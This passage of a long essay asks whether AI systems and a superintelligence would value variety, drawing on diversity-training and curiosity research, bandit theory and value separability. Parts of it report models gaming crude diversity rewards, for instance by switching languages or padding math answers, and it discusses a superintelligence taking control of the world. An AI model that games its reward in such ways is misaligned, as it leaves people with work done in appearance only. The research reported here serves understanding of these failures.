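Chen and Wang also found that DRY lowered accuracy on two math tests by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, whereas Weidmann and colleagues had found no loss on one of the same tests. The October experiments used smaller models, which may explain the difference. A derivation reuses expressions from line to line, and DRY starts penalizing a copied expression after a few tokens. DRY also reduced the models' success rate at repeating a text word for word on request from more than 90 percent to about 10 percent.

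None of these penalties changes the model. It still assigns the loop a higher probability than the alternatives, so the loop returns when the user switches the penalty off.

### Rewarding answers for being different

Training can make a model's separate answers differ if it rewards the model for giving answers unlike its others. Penalties on repeated tokens can't do this because they only apply to repetition within a single text.

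In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced DivPO, a different way to choose examples for preference training. The standard method takes several answers to one request and trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. DivPO instead trains the model to prefer the most unusual of the good answers to the most ordinary of the bad ones. The researchers tried three measures of how unusual an answer is: its probability under the model, how rare its words are among the other answers, and another language model's assessment.

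In one test, they asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 10,000 times to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Any answer in the right format earned full marks. The original model named more than one person in ten Astrid. The percentages in the paper imply roughly these counts:

| Training | Valid answers | Different first names | Different cities | Different occupations |
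|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,550 | 1,390 | 630 | 1,270 |
| Standard preference training | 10,000 | 1,160 | 320 | 1,080 |
| DivPO, using word rarity | 9,980 | 5,190 | 4,530 | 6,490 |

Standard training more than doubled the number of valid answers but produced fewer different names. All valid answers had the same score, so the reward didn't favor any of them. The drop in variety would be expected if training makes slightly more likely answers even more likely, even among equally good ones. DivPO nearly quadrupled the number of different names, and a separate quality score stayed the same as before training. The count doesn't exclude made-up cities.

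Increasing variety lowered quality more in a harder task, in which the model listed five words for a story with a given title. One version of DivPO produced 75 percent more different words than standard training but scored 6 percent lower on quality. For the title "The Eyes of the World", the standard model put "witness" in 11 of 16 lists and used 31 different words in total. The DivPO model used 58, with the same quality score.

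How DivPO measured variety had a large effect. Compared with the original model, it increased the number of different words by 35 percent when it used the model's own probabilities, 16 percent when it used word rarity, and 2 percent when another language model picked the most varied answers. That other model may have picked answers that differed in meaning, which a count of words would miss, so the 2 percent result doesn't show that it was the worst guide to variety.

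### Measuring differences in meaning

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to reward variety of meaning directly. They trained a classifier on human judgments to decide whether two answers mean essentially the same thing. Their method, DARLING, measures an answer's diversity as the share of the other answers that differ from it, then multiplies that by the answer's quality to get its reward. Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them play on the word "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its reward is two thirds of its quality score. The remaining two each differ from all the others, so they receive their full quality scores. If all four jokes were the same, every reward would be zero.

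Researchers trained the same kind of Llama model and counted how many meaningfully different answers it gave to a request. The original model averaged 5.3. Training on quality alone cut this to 2.1, while training with DARLING raised it slightly, to 5.5.

DARLING's answers were also better. A judge preferred them to a reference model's answers 55 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model trained on quality alone. More than half of this gain came from a separate change in how the training scaled its rewards, which alone raised the quality-only model to 53 percent. On one set of hard prompts, DARLING did slightly worse than quality-only training, 31 percent against 34, though the margins of error overlap.

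In contest math, DARLING raised accuracy on a single attempt by 3.5 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. The share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts rose by 8 and 10 points, respectively. Li and colleagues attribute the gains to exploration, because a model that tries different approaches during training has more chances to find one that works. Variety here was a means to better answers, the role Yudkowsky expected it to have for most optimizers.

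*Forty Shades of Blue* (September 2026) describes training one model to answer each request in six numbered roles, with no description of how the roles should differ. Training rewards each answer for its distance from the most similar other answer. Five identical answers therefore get no credit for being different, whereas an average distance would give them some credit if the sixth were very different. An answer gets this credit only if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to the same request.

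When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. Its average score on seven general tests rose from 63 to 73 percent, though most of the gain came from two tests. The results were weaker when the model reasoned before answering. On one set of creative requests, its variety score rose from 0.26 to 0.80, while quality fell from 4.9 to 3.4. When the model proposed new research papers without reasoning first, variety barely changed and quality still dropped a little.

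The six roles write their answers without seeing one another's. During training, the model acquires habits that make these answers differ, such as one role usually naming a particular kind of book. A system can therefore produce varied answers without keeping track of what it has said or having anything like an aversion to repeating it. A bored person, by contrast, remembers what she has already done and looks for something else.

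### Variety that satisfies only the measure

In an example from *Forty Shades of Blue*, the original model was asked six times for a well-received book and always gave *To Kill a Mockingbird*. After training, the six roles gave that novel, *The Great Gatsby*, *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. This is a clear improvement, but four of the titles contain "Night" or "Midnight". The measure of distance evidently gave this similarity little weight.

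Rewarding a cruder measure of variety worked less well. Li and colleagues replaced their classifier with a count of four-token sequences that appear in no other answer. In math, the model learned to raise its count by switching to another language or remarking on how difficult the problem was. Neither change offers a new way to solve the problem, and accuracy on a single attempt was 22.5 percent, compared with 23.4 percent with no diversity reward. On open-ended requests, the same reward gave 3.6 meaningfully different answers, while DARLING gave 5.5. A count of word sequences had already failed to detect that Olmo's stories were growing more alike, and here the model learned to exploit that weakness during training.

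The roles in *Forty Shades of Blue* also mixed languages until the researchers penalized it. Without a reward for quality, the model scored highest on variety, but its accuracy collapsed when it answered in its different roles.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) tries to avoid these tricks by describing variety in terms a reader would recognize. A language model sorts each story into one of nine genres, three styles and three tones, and the reward is highest when a group of stories is spread evenly over the categories. The language model's sorting agrees with people's 90 percent of the time, nearly as often as people agree with one another (92 percent). Stories that don't share names earn a further reward. The researchers limited how many names could count, because a model might otherwise have filled its stories with extra characters. Their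 method beat the alternatives by more than 9 percent on average across several measures of diversity, without a loss of quality.

But none of these rewards compares plots. A model could get the maximum reward by telling the same plot in every genre with new names. To a reader who cares about plots, this is not much better than the video game with recolored pixels. Each richer measure excludes some trivial differences, but its designer still has to decide which differences matter.

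### Agents that look for surprises

Diversity rewards for language models compare finished answers with each other. Researchers have also built agents whose reward depends on what the agents have already learned, which is closer to boredom.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. Each agent had a network that predicted what would happen next, and the agent's only reward was the error in that prediction. As the network learned to predict a situation, the reward for staying there shrank, so the agent did better by moving on.

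This worked surprisingly well. The better of the two main versions scored more points than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games, though it was never rewarded for points. The agents also tended to avoid dying. Death sent them back to the start of the game, where they got very little reward because they had seen it so often that they could predict it.

The approach fails when something stays unpredictable, which is called the "noisy TV" problem. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent a remote control that changed the channel at random. The agent could never predict the next picture, so it could keep collecting rewards by pressing the button. It learned to reach the goal of the maze much more slowly than without the television, although it still got there in some runs.

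One possible defense is to predict only the parts of the scene that the agent's actions can affect, which excludes static on a distant screen. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that this fails when the agent has a remote control, because its actions then affect the noise.

An agent in front of a noisy TV presses the same button all day because its designers explicitly rewarded it for novelty, and each press shows it a new picture.

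### Rewarding progress in learning

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a remedy in 1991. As Bhaskara and Wang (2026) explain in *Curiosity-Critic*, he first suggested rewarding an agent for its prediction error, and then suggested rewarding the reduction in that error:

learning progress = error before learning − error after learning.

Suppose an agent can watch any of three streams of ones and zeros. The constant stream is always 1, which the agent already predicts with 99 percent confidence. The random stream comes from a fair coin. In the learnable stream, each digit is 1 if the two digits before it differ and 0 if they match, which gives 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The agent doesn't know this rule at first, but the probability it assigns to the correct digit rises from 50 percent in the first hour to 75, 90 and 99 percent in the next three.

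Surprise, measured in bits, is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the agent gave to the digit that came up.

| Stream | Surprise, hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Progress from hour 1 to hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Learnable | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

An agent rewarded for surprise gets as much reward from the random stream as from the learnable one in the first hour, and more in every later hour, so it ends up watching coin tosses forever. If the agent is rewarded for learning progress instead, only the learnable stream gives it any reward, and that reward stops once the agent has mastered the stream. The agent then has no reason to stay, and will leave as soon as it finds something else it can learn.

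Progress is harder to measure in practice than in this table, because a single observation is unreliable evidence of whether an agent has improved, especially when the stream is noisy. Bhaskara and Wang train a second network to estimate the error that will remain when learning is complete, and reward the difference between the current error and that estimate. For the random stream the difference is 1.00 − 1.00, or zero. For the learnable stream it is 0.99 in the first hour, 0.40 in the second and 0.14 in the third. In a simple grid world that mixed learnable events with random ones, their method trained a more accurate predictor, and did so faster, than rewards for surprise or for visiting new places.

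### How close this comes to Yudkowsky's boredom

Learning progress is the closest this research comes to the novelty Yudkowsky wanted, which is roughly something to learn that earlier insights don't already cover. Both standards reject the constant stream, the random stream and any lesson already mastered. Learning progress also offers a way to settle the dispute about people who play the same racing game thousands of times. By this measure, a player finds something new in the game only while still getting better at predicting it.

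On this measure, novelty depends on the learner. In Bhaskara and Wang's method, a pattern too hard for the agent's network counts as noise, because the network's error on it will never fall. A stronger learner would find more to learn in the same world, but the easy patterns would stop being novel to it sooner.

The two standards differ on facts that an agent can memorize but not understand. Suppose an agent can reread a printed page of 1,000 coin tosses as often as it likes. Memorizing the page reduces the agent's surprise by 1 bit per digit, just as learning the rule did for the learnable stream. Once the agent knows the rule, later pages of that stream offer no further progress, but each new page of coin tosses offers another 1,000 bits. An agent with a good enough memory would therefore earn more by memorizing coin tosses forever than by discovering rules.

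*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a similar trap for one measure of curiosity. An agent using this measure would ignore a television that flips at random among a few preset pictures, but could watch forever if the television showed an endless series of new ones.

Schmidhuber later described the aim as progress in compression. Under this aim, an agent gains nothing by memorizing a printed page of coin tosses, because the memorized copy takes up as much storage as the page itself. The rule for the learnable stream fits in one sentence and replaces any number of digits, and finding it is closer to what people usually mean by an insight.

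Another weakness is that Schmidhuber's original rewards, as Bhaskara and Wang point out, depend only on what the agent is observing now and ignore any loss of what it learned earlier. An agent that forgot a lesson could earn the reward for it again, and one with a bad enough memory could keep earning rewards from a single lesson. The mind Yudkowsky describes, which enjoys the feeling of discovery without needing real discoveries, would be content with this. The goal that Bhaskara and Wang start from would penalize forgetting, because it counts changes in error over everything the agent has ever seen.

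Some proposals use a model's judgment instead of a formula. *LLM Daydreaming*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, suggests having one model look for connections between randomly chosen pairs of ideas while another rates each result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. A list of coin tosses would presumably score low on usefulness. But the rating is a learned score, and a model trained hard to maximize it could learn to exploit its weaknesses, as the over-optimized summarizer did with its scorer.

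### Variety without a term for it

Variety can also come from imitating varied human writing. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos relied on this before they introduced any reward for diversity. They first trained a base model further on 18 million tokens of human-written fiction and other creative writing. They then restored its ability to follow instructions by adding back the changes that instruction training had made to the original base model. They chose how much of those changes to restore with the aim of keeping the variety gained from the fiction.

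A KL penalty can also preserve variety, but only the variety that the reference model has. In the test with invented people, every valid answer earned the same score, so the ideal result under a penalty of any strength would leave Astrid as common among the valid answers as it was in the reference model. Lanchantin and colleagues add that developers can't freely strengthen the penalty, because it also keeps the model close to the reference model's worse answers.

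So the fourth premise is false as it stands. A base model's objective has no term for variety and doesn't need one. An agent whose returns diminish for each kind of thing doesn't need one either. DARLING's results in math suggest that variety during training can improve performance even when only the correctness of the final answers matters.

A weaker version of the premise is much more plausible. When one kind of answer scores slightly higher than the rest and nothing in the objective lowers the reward for further copies, inherited variety lasts only until training removes it. This happened when Li and colleagues trained their Llama model on quality alone. Adding a term for variety can prevent that loss, but it protects only the differences it can measure. DARLING prevented the loss this way, and the adjusted rewards of GX-Chen and Sinha were meant to do the same.

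## Where the analogy to a superintelligence's goals holds and where it fails

The last premise of the argument from analogy is that the tendency to repeat carries over from text generators to the goals of a superintelligence. The analogy could fail for four reasons. A repetition loop comes from a model's predictions, which aren't goals. Diversity collapse happens across separate answers, whereas a superintelligence would shape a single world. An agent with almost any goal has practical reasons to try new things. And language models learn from human writing, so they might pick up the human liking for variety.

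### Predicting a loop and wanting one

A forecaster can predict rain every day for a month without liking rain. Similarly, a loop under greedy decoding shows what a model predicts will come next in a text that has already repeated itself, but not whether the model would choose a repetitive text over a varied one.

During a base model's training, each next token comes from a text that somebody has already written, and the model's prediction can't change it. Training therefore never rewards the model for steering a text toward something easy to predict. A system that minimized the same prediction penalty on its own writing would do very well by repeating itself, because loops are easy to predict. A token with a probability of 0.99 incurs a penalty of only 0.01, while GPT-2's perplexity of about 12 on human writing corresponds to an average penalty of 2.5 per token.

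Reward training scores text that the model has written, so the model can raise its score by changing what it writes. This makes reward training a much closer analogy to an agent with a goal. For example, when Wang, Hou and colleagues rewarded a model for confidence in its own tokens, its writing became more formulaic.

Someone could reply that a prediction becomes an action as soon as a program carries it out. If a language model operates a computer, its tokens are commands. A model stuck in a loop then sends the same command repeatedly, and each command affects the computer even if the model is only predicting.

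One can tell a goal from a habit by disturbing the system and seeing whether it returns to the same outcome. A paperclip maximizer that lost a factory would build another. Lee and colleagues in effect ran this test on loops by replacing the first two tokens of each one. The share of greedily decoded texts that looped fell by more than half. The over-trained story model behaved more like an agent with a goal. It reached a wedding party from every story opening it received, and at least once it abandoned the story to get there.

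Even the wedding parties don't show that the model has a goal in the full sense. If it wanted stories about weddings, it would also ask for them when commissioning stories from another writer, which it might not do if it only had a habit of writing them. Repetitive loops are even weaker evidence of a goal, because larger models in the same family loop less.

### One novel, printed many times

Diversity collapse makes a model's answers resemble each other, but each answer can still be varied within itself. A model that writes the same novel for every request may still have written one with a hundred characters and no two chapters alike. A superintelligence that took control of the world would, in effect, give only one answer. Diversity collapse would mean that it would arrange the world the same way if history were run again, but that arrangement might contain a million different cities.

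Getting from collapse across samples to a monotonous world therefore takes a further assumption about how the goal scores the parts of a world. The usual assumption is that it scores each part separately and adds up the results. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give a precise definition of the property this relies on. They write about the value of populations, but the definition fits any goal. Let Z be everything a choice leaves unaffected. A goal is separable if

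X + Z is better than Y + Z exactly when X is better than Y.

An agent with a separable goal can decide what to do with one galaxy without knowing what is in the others. If making lemon cheesecake is the best use of one galaxy, it is also the best use of any other galaxy with the same resources.

*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the long-term future, considers what the best possible outcome would be if value is separable. Some arrangement of matter must then yield the most value per unit of resources, and the best outcome consists of as many copies of that arrangement as the resources allow. The essay doesn't specify the arrangement's size, which might be that of a planet with a long history or of a sugar-cube-sized computer running a brief experience of bliss.

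How monotonous the result would be depends heavily on the size of the repeated unit. A universe of identical sugar cubes is about as repetitive as anything can be. In a universe of identical planets, each with billions of different people, only somebody who traveled between planets would notice the repetition. A commenter under MacAskill's replies to comments on *The Saturation View* thinks that many copies of an improved Earth are not obviously worse than a more varied universe. The commenter adds that the best unit may have to be fairly large. If relationships are part of a good life, and a relationship with one's own clone is worth less, the best world could not consist of copies of a single happy person.

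### Copies without adding up

A goal can favor copies even if it isn't a sum of separate scores. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill, derives this from two principles that most theories of population ethics accept. One is that a world gets better if somebody's life improves and nobody's gets worse. The other is that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same number of lives at each level of well-being.

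Suppose three people lead very different lives, worth 8, 9 and 10. Raising the two lower lives to 10 improves the world. By the principle about levels, the resulting world is exactly as good as one with three copies of the best life, so the three copies are better than the original, varied world. Their total value is higher, at 30 rather than 27, and so is their average value, at 10 rather than 9. But average value isn't separable, because whether adding a life worth 9 raises the average depends on how well off everyone else is.

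Separability is enough to make copies attractive, but an agent can prefer copies without it. Both the total and the average depend on how good each thing is, but not on what kind of thing it is.

Under this argument, three copies of a life worth 10 are as good as three different lives worth 10 each, just as two correct solutions to a math problem are equally good. Copies are better only when resources are limited and one kind of life makes the best use of them.

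MacAskill regards a universe of copies as a serious loss, and his draft proposes a way of valuing variety directly. Each experience adds value to its region of the space of possible experiences, but it adds less the fuller that region already is. Two copies of a blissful experience are worth almost twice as much as one, but after a great many copies, a slightly less pleasant experience of a different kind adds more than another copy would.

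In the replies, MacAskill compares this with the view that identical experiences count only once. On that view, a perfect copy adds nothing, but a copy in which a background object has a different color adds nearly the full value of the original. The best future would then be a vast number of almost identical lives that differ in unimportant details. This is the same problem as the recolored video game, and it arises even though the goal forbids exact repetition. MacAskill's proposal avoids it by treating near-duplicates like duplicates, which requires a measure of how similar two experiences are. The draft does not settle whether anything independent of the theory could supply that measure.

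### Diminishing returns in a large universe

The square-root agent made about equal amounts of lemon and vanilla cheesecake because each flavor had diminishing returns. That result depends on how much cheesecake already exists.

Suppose the agent's goal counts cheesecake wherever it is, and that distant galaxies beyond its reach hold 10,000 units of each flavor. The agent has ingredients for 100 more. The value of a little extra lemon is proportional to 1.00 divided by the square root of all the lemon in existence. After the agent has made 100 units of lemon, that value is 1.00/√10,100, or 0.00995. For vanilla it is 0.99/√10,000, or 0.00990. Lemon is still worth more, so the agent makes only lemon. If the distant galaxies instead held far more lemon than vanilla, it would make only vanilla.

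Tarsney and Thomas prove general results of this type. If a choice leaves a large enough population unaffected, average utilitarianism and several other non-additive theories rank the options almost as an additive theory would. *No Easy Eutopia* applies the same reasoning to theories that put an upper limit on the value of the whole universe. On these theories, value follows a curve that flattens out, but one civilization can move only a tiny distance along it, and over that distance the curve is nearly straight.

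Diminishing returns therefore protect variety less reliably than the original cheesecake example suggested. But this applies only if a large amount of the valued thing already exists, which may be true of happiness, if there is life elsewhere, but presumably not of cheesecake. It also doesn't apply if the agent's goal covers only what the agent itself produces.

### Separate answers in a shared world

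A good reply to the distinction between samples and worlds is that separate answers often end up in the same world. If a million shopkeepers ask a model for a slogan and all get the same one, it appears in a million shop windows. The scorer rated each slogan separately, so the scores didn't account for this repetition.

MacAskill describes something similar on a larger scale. Many future beings might each look for the best life and settle on the same one, even if all of them would have preferred a more varied world. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but together they make the world uniform without any single agent having planned it. Preventing this would require coordination.

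If reward training does give a future system a goal, scoring one task at a time might not determine the form of that goal. One system might add up the value of separate regions, while another has diminishing returns for each kind of thing. Because no training task involves dividing up a thousand galaxies, the two could behave identically and earn the same scores throughout training, then differ only when they had a universe to arrange. This is no reason to expect the additive goal, but good behavior on separate tasks can't rule it out.

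### How much exploring is worth

An agent that doesn't care about novelty still has to find out what works. Yudkowsky argues that it will explore less as there is less left to gain. In his 2009 essay *In Praise of Boredom*, which contains his sketch of the paperclip maximizer, he adds that trying something new will usually be worth less than repeating the best method found so far, unless the agent values novelty in itself. An agent that can work out the answer by thinking may not need many trials.

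Suppose a diner knows a restaurant where every meal is worth 7 out of 10. A new restaurant has a 10 percent chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth 2, and one visit is enough to tell. The first visit has an expected value of 2.8, which is 4.2 points less than a meal at the familiar restaurant. But there is a 10 percent chance that the diner gains 3 points on every later visit, for an expected gain of 0.3 points per visit. Under this value-of-information calculation, trying the new restaurant is worthwhile if the diner expects more than 14 later visits. A diner who is about to move away should stay with the familiar restaurant, even if the menu has become tedious.

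In the same essay, Yudkowsky wonders whether people become more tolerant of repetition with age because they have less time left to use what they discover.

For repeated choices with uncertain results, there is an exact theorem. In a two-armed bandit, named after slot machines, an agent chooses between two machines again and again without knowing how often each one pays. Suppose machine A pays a dollar on 80 percent of plays and machine B on 50 percent. Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, explain a result that the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins published in 1985. Any strategy that performs well whatever the machines' true payouts has to play the worse machine at least about

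log T / D

times in T plays, when T is large. D is the KL divergence between the payouts of the worse machine and those of the better one, and it measures how quickly experience can tell them apart. Here it is

0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.223.

The logarithm comes from the risk of giving up on B by mistake. If B were slightly better than A, the chance that it would still look like a 50 percent machine after n plays would be roughly e^(−0.223n), and an agent that gave up on it would lose an amount proportional to T. The expected loss is therefore proportional to T × e^(−0.223n), and n has to be about log T / 0.223 to keep it from growing with T.

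| Total plays | Plays of the worse machine | Share of all plays |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 31 | 3.1% |
| 1,000,000 | About 62 | 0.006% |
| 1,000,000,000 | About 93 | 0.000009% |

Going from a thousand plays to a million only doubles the amount of exploration. The agent never becomes certain enough to stop exploring entirely, but the share of its time spent exploring approaches zero. Logarithmic growth is the theoretical minimum, and *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) notes that researchers have found strategies whose losses grow at that rate, in some cases with the best possible constant.

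One such strategy adds a bonus to each machine's average payout so far and then plays the machine with the highest sum. In a version that Ren and Zhang analyze, the bonus is

σ × √(2 log T / n),

where σ is the typical spread of a machine's payouts and n is the number of times the agent has played it. With a spread of 0.5 and a million plays in total, the bonus is 0.83 after ten plays and 0.08 after a thousand. An observer might say that the agent is curious about the machine it has neglected. But the bonus is part of a method for earning money, and it shrinks as the agent learns.

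### Boredom as a useful drive

Yudkowsky's critics reply that nearly every capable agent will end up with boredom because it is useful for almost any goal. Programs often fail by getting stuck, and boredom, on this account, signals that an agent has exhausted its present opportunities and should try something else. One critic gives the example of a gold-mining agent that would never tire of digging profitable holes but would tire of scientific research that led nowhere.

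*Position Paper: Bounded Alignment* (2025) similarly lists curiosity among the drives that any generally intelligent agent needs to succeed in a complex and ever-changing world. Engineers have also tried to build such drives. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a paper about language-model agents, cites a 1991 paper by Schmidhuber on implementing curiosity and boredom in neural networks that control an agent.

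Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a mind could investigate new things without delighting in discovery. A curious person might investigate a patch of odd-looking dirt, which could hide treasure, for no particular reason. A calculating mind could investigate it too, having noticed that oddities have sometimes proved useful. It could adopt a policy of always investigating strange squawking from the bathroom, and of investigating discolored ground whenever this takes little effort. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that human curiosity is well tuned, since students often find the real explanation of lightning duller than the stories about Thor, although it is far more useful.

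Strong feelings about repetition can also do harm. A professional poker player with the best known strategy should keep using it through a year of bad luck, because changing it out of boredom would lose money.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as boredom. The gold-mining agent "gets bored" of fruitless research, but it keeps digging identical holes for as long as they contain gold, as Yudkowsky predicted. The critics are right that a capable agent will show something like boredom while it is searching, but they need a further argument to show that it will want variety once searching no longer helps.

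### Whether the search would ever end

Some critics supply that argument by claiming that the search would never end. A paperclip maximizer would have to do mathematics, design new technology and perhaps prepare for conflict with aliens. One critic expects its career to fill more interesting books than humanity has written so far. Another points out that no general method can solve every instance of certain mathematical problems. If such problems are at all relevant to paperclips, an agent could keep finding new ones forever.

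Yudkowsky concedes much of this in his cheesecake example, where the superintelligence devotes a whole galaxy to research. The Milky Way has hundreds of billions of stars, so this research could easily involve more discovery than all of human history. The outcome is monotonous when measured by the share of the universe devoted to discovery, which is one part in a billion in the example, but not when measured by the total amount of discovery. Yudkowsky is concerned with what the other galaxies could have contained, and he also doubts that anybody would be there to enjoy the research.

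The argument from unsolvable problems is weaker. An agent needs to solve only the instances that affect its goal, and it can often work around those. Evidence from games also suggests that strategies can become duller as play approaches perfection. Weak players have few coherent strategies, good players have many, and perfect players may again have very few. Elden Ring is a video game designed to challenge skilled players for hours. In 2022 one commentator observed that experts could finish it in under seven minutes, mostly by running through a few doors and twitching in place. Repeating that route takes almost none of the ingenuity needed to find it.

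Games have fixed rules, however, and a universe with other intelligent agents in it might not stay still.

### Worlds that keep changing

The logarithmic result assumes the machines never change. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) lets the payouts vary over time and limits only the total amount of change. It measures an agent's loss relative to someone who always knows which machine is currently best. In the worst case, this loss grows at least in proportion to T^(2/3).

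| Environment | How the loss grows with T | Increase from 1,000 to 1,000,000 plays |
|---|---|---|
| Two particular machines that never change | log T | 2 times |
| The hardest machines that never change | √T | About 32 times |
| Machines with a limited total amount of change | T^(2/3) | 100 times |
| Machines that go on changing at a steady rate | T | 1,000 times |

Old results become unreliable in a changing environment, so the agent has to forget some of what it learned and check again. Besbes and colleagues conclude that change encourages more exploration. In the last row of the table, the loss per play never approaches zero, so the agent always has something to gain by checking.

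Non-stationary bandit problems, in which the slot machines' payouts change over time, are the best mathematical support for the critics, since an agent facing them can't finish exploring. But this exploration is not much like seeking novelty. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) studies methods that give less weight to old observations or use only recent ones. An agent using such a method keeps returning to machines it has played many times, in case one has improved, and may do so forever without looking for a new one.

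Competition is the most plausible source of endless change. One critic of Yudkowsky compared animals informally and concluded that parrots, dogs and humans get bored, but spiders, sea urchins and most fish apparently don't. The animals that get bored tend to live longer and face more varied conditions, so they have more to learn. The critic argued that if intelligent rivals keep changing the environment, only minds that constantly learn will remain powerful, and those minds will get bored.

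This argument applies only while a superintelligence has rivals. One that had defeated or absorbed them all would no longer face that pressure, and this is the situation Yudkowsky had in mind. Competition also doesn't always favor complicated minds. In contests where computer programs compete for limited memory, small programs that copy themselves quickly have often beaten more sophisticated ones.

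As far as anyone can tell, evolution gave parrots a dislike of monotony rather than a way to calculate the value of information, and they keep that dislike even in a cage where exploring is useless. A training process that rewards exploration might produce a similarly crude drive, because a drive may be easier to learn than a good calculation. But the drive might not last. An engineer who wanted the most capable agent possible could give it boredom early on and let the boredom fade as the agent learned better ways to decide what to investigate.

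### Exploring and valuing novelty

Whether an agent explores is independent of whether it values a varied outcome. The paperclip maximizer explores thoroughly and produces a uniform world. Conversely, suppose an agent wants one card for every legal chess position and already knows how to list the positions and print the cards. It has nothing left to discover, so it repeats the same printing routine until it runs out of material, but every card it prints is different.

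The arguments about useful drives and changing environments concern exploration. They show that a capable agent will probably vary its methods as long as doing so helps it achieve its goal, but not that it will care whether its final products differ from one another. For the agent to care about that, variety has to be part of its goal, either as an explicit term or through diminishing returns for each kind of product.

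### What models might inherit from human writing

Yudkowsky's aliens and paperclip maximizers have no connection with human culture, but language models learn from human writing, much of it by people who complain of boredom and praise originality. If future systems develop from such models, they might value variety because people do.

A model could learn from this writing to produce varied text, which is what base training rewards. It could also learn that people value variety, or come to value variety itself. Knowing about a value is poor evidence of having it, since a novelist can understand jealousy without being jealous.

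Later training weakens a language model's habit of producing varied text. The full training of the Olmo 3 models removed about two thirds of the base model's variety. Much of that loss came from imitating other models, but training for quality alone also made Li and colleagues' Llama model much less varied. If an AI's taste for variety were only this habit, later training could remove most of it before the AI had any power.

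Knowledge of what people find varied seems to last longer. The language model that Solati Dehkordi and Lampos used to classify stories by genre, style and tone agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. But narrow training can remove knowledge too. The models that Dierking and colleagues trained to favor one side of a conflict between values often could no longer tell which response belonged to the other side.

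It is much harder to establish whether any model values variety for its own sake. When Szeider left models alone, some of them took up one new project after another, but their instructions had told them to explore. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, suggests that people supply part of the variety there. It combines interviews with a comparison of 53 pairs of users and agents. People whose agents produced the most novel material tended to value novelty as an end in itself. This is a correlation in a small group, and it doesn't rule out that the models contribute too. But if the models strongly liked novelty themselves, the users' attitudes would probably matter less.

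An AI might also end up with a distorted taste for variety. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another short answer in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that valued interesting things would almost certainly find more interesting uses for the matter humans are made of. Its idea of what is interesting might also be nothing like ours. An agent that valued new information in the crudest sense, for example, could fill a galaxy with lists of coin tosses.

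An inherited taste might still be more durable than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. They expect an AI with a drive toward curiosity to consider replacing it with a more efficient calculation. But in their own example, an AI that makes titanium cubes refuses to become one that seeks happiness, because the change would lead to fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued a varied universe for its own sake would refuse to remove that value, because the universe would end up less varied. The calculation could replace a liking for variety only if the AI valued variety as a means to something else.

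Much therefore depends on whether training makes a system value variety for its own sake or only gives it a useful habit of producing variety. Evolution did both in humans, beginning with the useful habit. Models lose variety in later training, which is a reason for pessimism, but this loss concerns what they write when asked for one answer. A model whose stories have all become similar might still choose a thousand different books for a library. Letting models choose between whole collections, without telling them to favor variety, would test this more directly than counting distinct stories again.

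### Evidence and illustration

The results from reward training are evidence for one part of the analogy. They show that scoring answers one at a time can remove variety that a model learned from human writing, even when nobody intends it. Any system trained this way faces the same pressure, whatever its size. How far that pressure shapes a system's goals, as well as its outputs, is still conjecture, and so is the form those goals would take if the system could rearrange the whole world.

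Repetition loops are useful only as an illustration of a process that can repeat one sentence without getting bored. They come from predictions and errors in learning, so they don't indicate what a system would do with power. The long conversations about cosmic unity are also only illustrations, at least until somebody shows that the models were aiming at that state. The argument about exploration doesn't depend on evidence from chatbots, because it follows from what it takes to pursue a fixed goal in a stable world.
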